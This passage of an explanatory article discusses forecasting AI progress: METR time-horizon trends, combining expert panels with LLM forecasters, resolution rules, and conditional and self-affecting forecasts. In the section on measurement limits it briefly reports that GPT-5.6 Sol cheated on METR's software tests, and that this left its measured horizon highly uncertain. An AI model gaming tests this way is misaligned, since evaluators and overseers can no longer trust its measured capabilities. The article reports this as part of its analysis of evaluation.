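The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert "8 hours or more". That is slightly harder than reaching an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours, the milestone used in the trend projection, because an AI system with that horizon would do worse on longer tasks. If panelists imagined a typical task of 16 hours, the required horizon would double, but this would add only four to seven months, too little to explain a forecast of 2030.

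The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Their median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implied a doubling about every seven months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight by the end of 2030 would take only 1.23 more doublings in four years, or one every 39 months. The superforecasters' medians imply a slowdown to one every 20 months. Medians from two questions can come from different people, so any given forecaster may not have expected such a slowdown. But the organisers could have shown panelists the implied slowdown and asked whether they expected it.

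By November, the faster trend looked much better than the experts' median. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, with task lengths doubling every 3.6 months. The Mythos preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, which was at least 5.2 times its 80% horizon. If a work week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours for the newer models, a ratio of 5.2 gives an 80% horizon of about 7.7 hours. That is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small change in the ratio could put it on either side.

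### Combining the trend, the panel and an LLM

To make a hybrid forecast, the ministry needs a precise question with a deadline. On May 8 it could have asked whether METR would publish an 80% horizon of at least eight hours by December 31. The horizon would have had to double 1.37 times in 237 days, so the answer depended mostly on whether it would double at least every 5.7 months. Only the faster of the two trends implied that it would.

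Someone still has to estimate how likely each pace is. Suppose a forecaster using the trend gives a 70% chance that the horizon will double fast enough, and the panel gives 10%, which would be reasonable for people whose median year is 2030. Averaging the probabilities gives 40%, and averaging the log-odds gives 34%.

A pooled forecast of 40% would have a Brier score of 0.36 if the event happened, compared with 0.09 for the trend forecast and 0.81 for the panel. If it didn't happen, the scores would be 0.16, 0.49 and 0.01. Lower is better, so the pooled forecast can't have the best score on a single question, but it avoids the worst. Pooling is a sensible choice for a ministry that doesn't yet know whether trends or panels are more reliable on such questions.

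The ministry should pool probabilities for a fixed deadline instead of averaging dates. Averaging October 2026 and 2030 gives a date in 2028, which would seem odd both to someone who expects the recent trend to continue and to someone who expects it to stop soon.

A person can then adjust for facts that the trend leaves out. For example, METR publishes an estimate only when it considers the estimate reliable, and at one point it had no time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If the trend gives a 70% chance that a capable model arrives in time, and there is an 80% chance that METR would then publish a qualifying estimate before the deadline, the forecast falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

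*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. This was a good reason to expect fast progress, but METR's chart covers only public models, so these could affect the answer by December only if Anthropic released them in time. Naam found that AI performed much worse on real research work than expected from METR's trend. This is a reason to expect smaller effects on jobs, but it hardly affects what METR will measure on its own tasks.

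An LLM forecaster could search METR's update log, forecast many deadlines at once and repeat the exercise every week. It could also flag the slowdown implied by the experts' two medians. But it has to find the latest figure. If it had missed the May 8 update and started from 1.5 hours on April 20, even the fast trend would not have reached eight hours until late February 2027. Using a starting value that was 18 days old would have pushed back the predicted date as much as choosing the slow trend.

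After the LLM finds the data, a person should check the starting value and the resolution rule before pooling the LLM's probability with the panel's. The LLM's probability should get less weight if it is already based on the trend or the panel's forecast.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

The question might have no clear answer even if AI improves as fast as the trend implies. When it introduced its January task suite, METR (2026) warned that the suite had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. Only five of the 228 tasks had lengths of 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

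METR could have trouble measuring an 80% horizon of eight hours, even though that is below 16 hours, because it has to fit a whole curve. With the slope of 1 used earlier, a model with that 80% horizon would have a 50% horizon of 32 hours, longer than any task in the suite. METR would then have few failures from which to estimate where the model's success rate drops.

The estimates are uncertain even for less capable models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon could be from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR doesn't consider any figure in that range reliable.

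The question writer must decide in advance how the question resolves if METR doesn't publish a usable number. Treating a missing number as "no" would be a serious mistake, because forecasters who expected slow progress would score well when the models had become too capable to measure.

Under a better rule, the question would resolve "yes" if METR's lower confidence limit is above eight hours, even if the upper limit is unknown. The rule should also specify how to count cheating and whether results from a new task suite qualify. The choice of suite matters because METR added much longer tasks in November, and an earlier change of suite had raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by more than half, though the model had not changed. If no reliable estimate exists by the deadline, the question should resolve as ambiguous.

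### Conditional and causal forecasts

The labour ministry's question is only about what will happen. Someone considering a law also wants to know what difference the law would make, and a conditional forecast can be badly misleading about that.

Suppose dangerous and calm years are equally likely, and governments usually pass AI safety laws in response to danger. Suppose also that these laws reduce the chance of serious harm in both kinds of year.

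| Kind of year | Chance that the law passes | Harm with the law | Harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 20% | 5% | 10% |

In 100 such years, governments pass the law in 40 dangerous years and 10 calm ones. Harm occurs in 12 of those dangerous years and, on average, 0.5 of the calm ones, which is 25% of the 50 years with the law. The other 50 years include 10 dangerous years and 40 calm ones. Harm occurs in 4 of those dangerous years and 4 of the calm ones, which is 16% of the 50 years without the law.

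A forecaster should therefore put the chance of harm at 25% if the law passes and 16% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, yet the law seems to increase the chance of harm by nine percentage points because its passage is evidence that the year is dangerous.

To find the law's effect, she has to keep the mix of dangerous and calm years the same. If the law applied in all 100 years, harm would occur in 15 dangerous years and 2.5 calm ones, or 17.5% of the total. If it never applied, harm would occur in 20 dangerous years and 5 calm ones, or 25%. The law reduces the average risk by 7.5 percentage points.

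Astral Codex Ten describes how LLM forecasters could apply this method on a larger scale, by making a separate conditional forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances and then comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which software could handle but a human panel could not. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

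The method also depends on choosing the right circumstances to correct for. If forecasters don't think of the danger that led to the law, they can't correct for it. They can also correct for too much. For example, if the law works by making companies test their models more, comparing only years with equal amounts of testing would hide the law's benefit.

The same issue affects the biological-risk study. An LLM that matched top virologists by early 2026 would probably have many other new abilities, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may include the risk from faster AI progress in general. A policy that removed only the model's skill at troubleshooting virology might therefore reduce the risk by much less than 1.2 percentage points. The bias could go the other way for the safeguards. If forecasters assumed that governments would require screening only after a frightening incident, they would have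 underestimated how much screening itself helps.

Astral Codex Ten reports that LLM forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional was. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person, and were preparing a new benchmark to find out. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts as a feature.

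Testing forecasts tied to policy decisions is slow because a conditional question can be scored only if its condition is met. If each condition has a 10% chance, a researcher needs about 1,000 questions to get 100 scores. Those scores measure how well forecasters predict what happens if a policy is adopted, not how well they predict its effects, because nobody sees the same year without the policy. Researchers can avoid this problem by using games such as Freeciv, which they can replay with and without a policy.

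### How governments and AI companies use forecasts

Governments have started to buy forecasts from AI companies. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation. The article doesn't identify any decision that changed as a result. According to Astral Codex Ten, politicians are hard to persuade with forecasts, and people who fund AI safety work would be easier to convince.

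The biological-risk study has a clearer connection to policy because it estimated the effect of screening synthetic DNA orders. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, the US had a national policy for nucleic acid screening by late November 2026. The policy came after the study, but the forecasts may not have influenced it, since biosecurity experts had other reasons to want screening.

AI companies have more direct uses for forecasts because their safety policies contain thresholds. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed it, based on METR's finding that progress was about twice as fast as before. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier was at least 1.5. A safety plan based on Greenblatt's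 forecast would probably have been late. This is evidence that measurements can trigger a threshold, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed its plans, because Cotra was giving her own reading of the policy.

OpenAI has proposed that laboratories track and disclose signs that AI is speeding up its own development, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Zvi writes that the company also published figures on improvements in its models' initial training and suggested using them to set the pace of development. If other laboratories published such figures, outside forecasters would have much better data.

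Forecasters can also help decide in advance how to interpret a test result. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict the effects of AI under several hypothetical evaluation results. The estimates are rough because only 18 people took part, but as with conditional trees, recording them before the results are known makes a surprising result harder to explain away.

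Even a good forecast may not change a decision. Suppose an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and a government would pay up to $10 million to prevent each death. In the study's influenza scenario, safeguards reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would prevent an average of 850 deaths and justify spending up to $8.5 billion a year. If the annual risk is only 0.2%, even eliminating it would prevent an average of 200 deaths and justify up to $2 billion a year. Under either estimate, safeguards that cost $1 billion a year could be worthwhile and ones that cost $20 billion would be too expensive. The choice between the forecasts matters mainly when the annual cost is between $2 billion and $8.5 billion.

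Researchers could study whether forecasts affect policy by asking officials, before they see a forecast, to write down what they plan to do and what estimate would change their minds. The researchers could then compare those answers with what the officials did. Without such a record, they might easily credit a forecast for a decision that officials would have made anyway.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

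A forecast can turn out wrong because it changed policy. If a government requires screening because a panel predicted an epidemic, the screening may prevent the epidemic. The panel's forecast would then get a poor Brier score, even though it may have saved many lives.

Sometimes no published probability can be right, because publishing it changes the risk. In the study's influenza scenario, suppose the annual risk is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. The government has an 80% chance of adopting them if the published forecast is at least 1%, but only a 10% chance if it is lower. Publishing a forecast of 1% or more would therefore make the overall risk 0.57%, while publishing a lower one would make it about 1.17%.

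If the panel publishes 1.25%, the true risk becomes 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 1.25% = 0.57%, so the forecast is too high. If the panel anticipates this and publishes 0.57%, the government will probably do nothing, and the true risk becomes 0.1 × 0.4% + 0.9 × 1.25%, or about 1.17%. Any forecast of 1% or more leads to a risk of 0.57%, and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 1.17%, so no forecast the panel publishes can match the resulting risk.

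It can avoid the problem by publishing both the 1.25% and the 0.4%. Neither forecast depends on what the government decides, as long as the two estimate the safeguards' effect and don't just reflect the conditions under which governments tend to adopt them. Officials can also see from the pair how much difference their choice makes, which they can't see from a single probability.

Forecasts of AI progress can also change its pace. Lee thinks METR's chart has done much to create the impression that progress is accelerating. If that impression attracts investment, companies can buy more computing power, which may help make the forecast come true. People may instead try to slow progress down. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown after several hacking incidents involving AI agents. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI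 supported the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. If concern about rapid progress leads companies to slow down, forecasts that extended the earlier trend will be too high, even if they correctly described what would have happened otherwise.

Publishing the evidence behind a forecast can also affect AI progress. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's assessment to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers. Releasing those details might therefore have accelerated the progress METR was trying to measure.

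LLM forecasters make such feedback more likely because many people can consult the same system at once. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane told AFP that AI forecasting is probably already having a small effect on financial markets, because some of the company's customers use it to trade. If traders push a prediction-market price towards an LLM's forecast, the price will seem to confirm the forecast without adding new information. Anyone who combines the two would then count the LLM's forecast twice.

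Organisers can collect some forecasts privately and keep them sealed until the questions resolve. A sealed forecast can't influence the outcome unless the forecaster acts on it, so its score is easier to interpret. But it also can't warn anyone, so for a question about a dangerous capability, it would make more sense to publish the forecast and state what response it assumes, even though its score will be harder to interpret.
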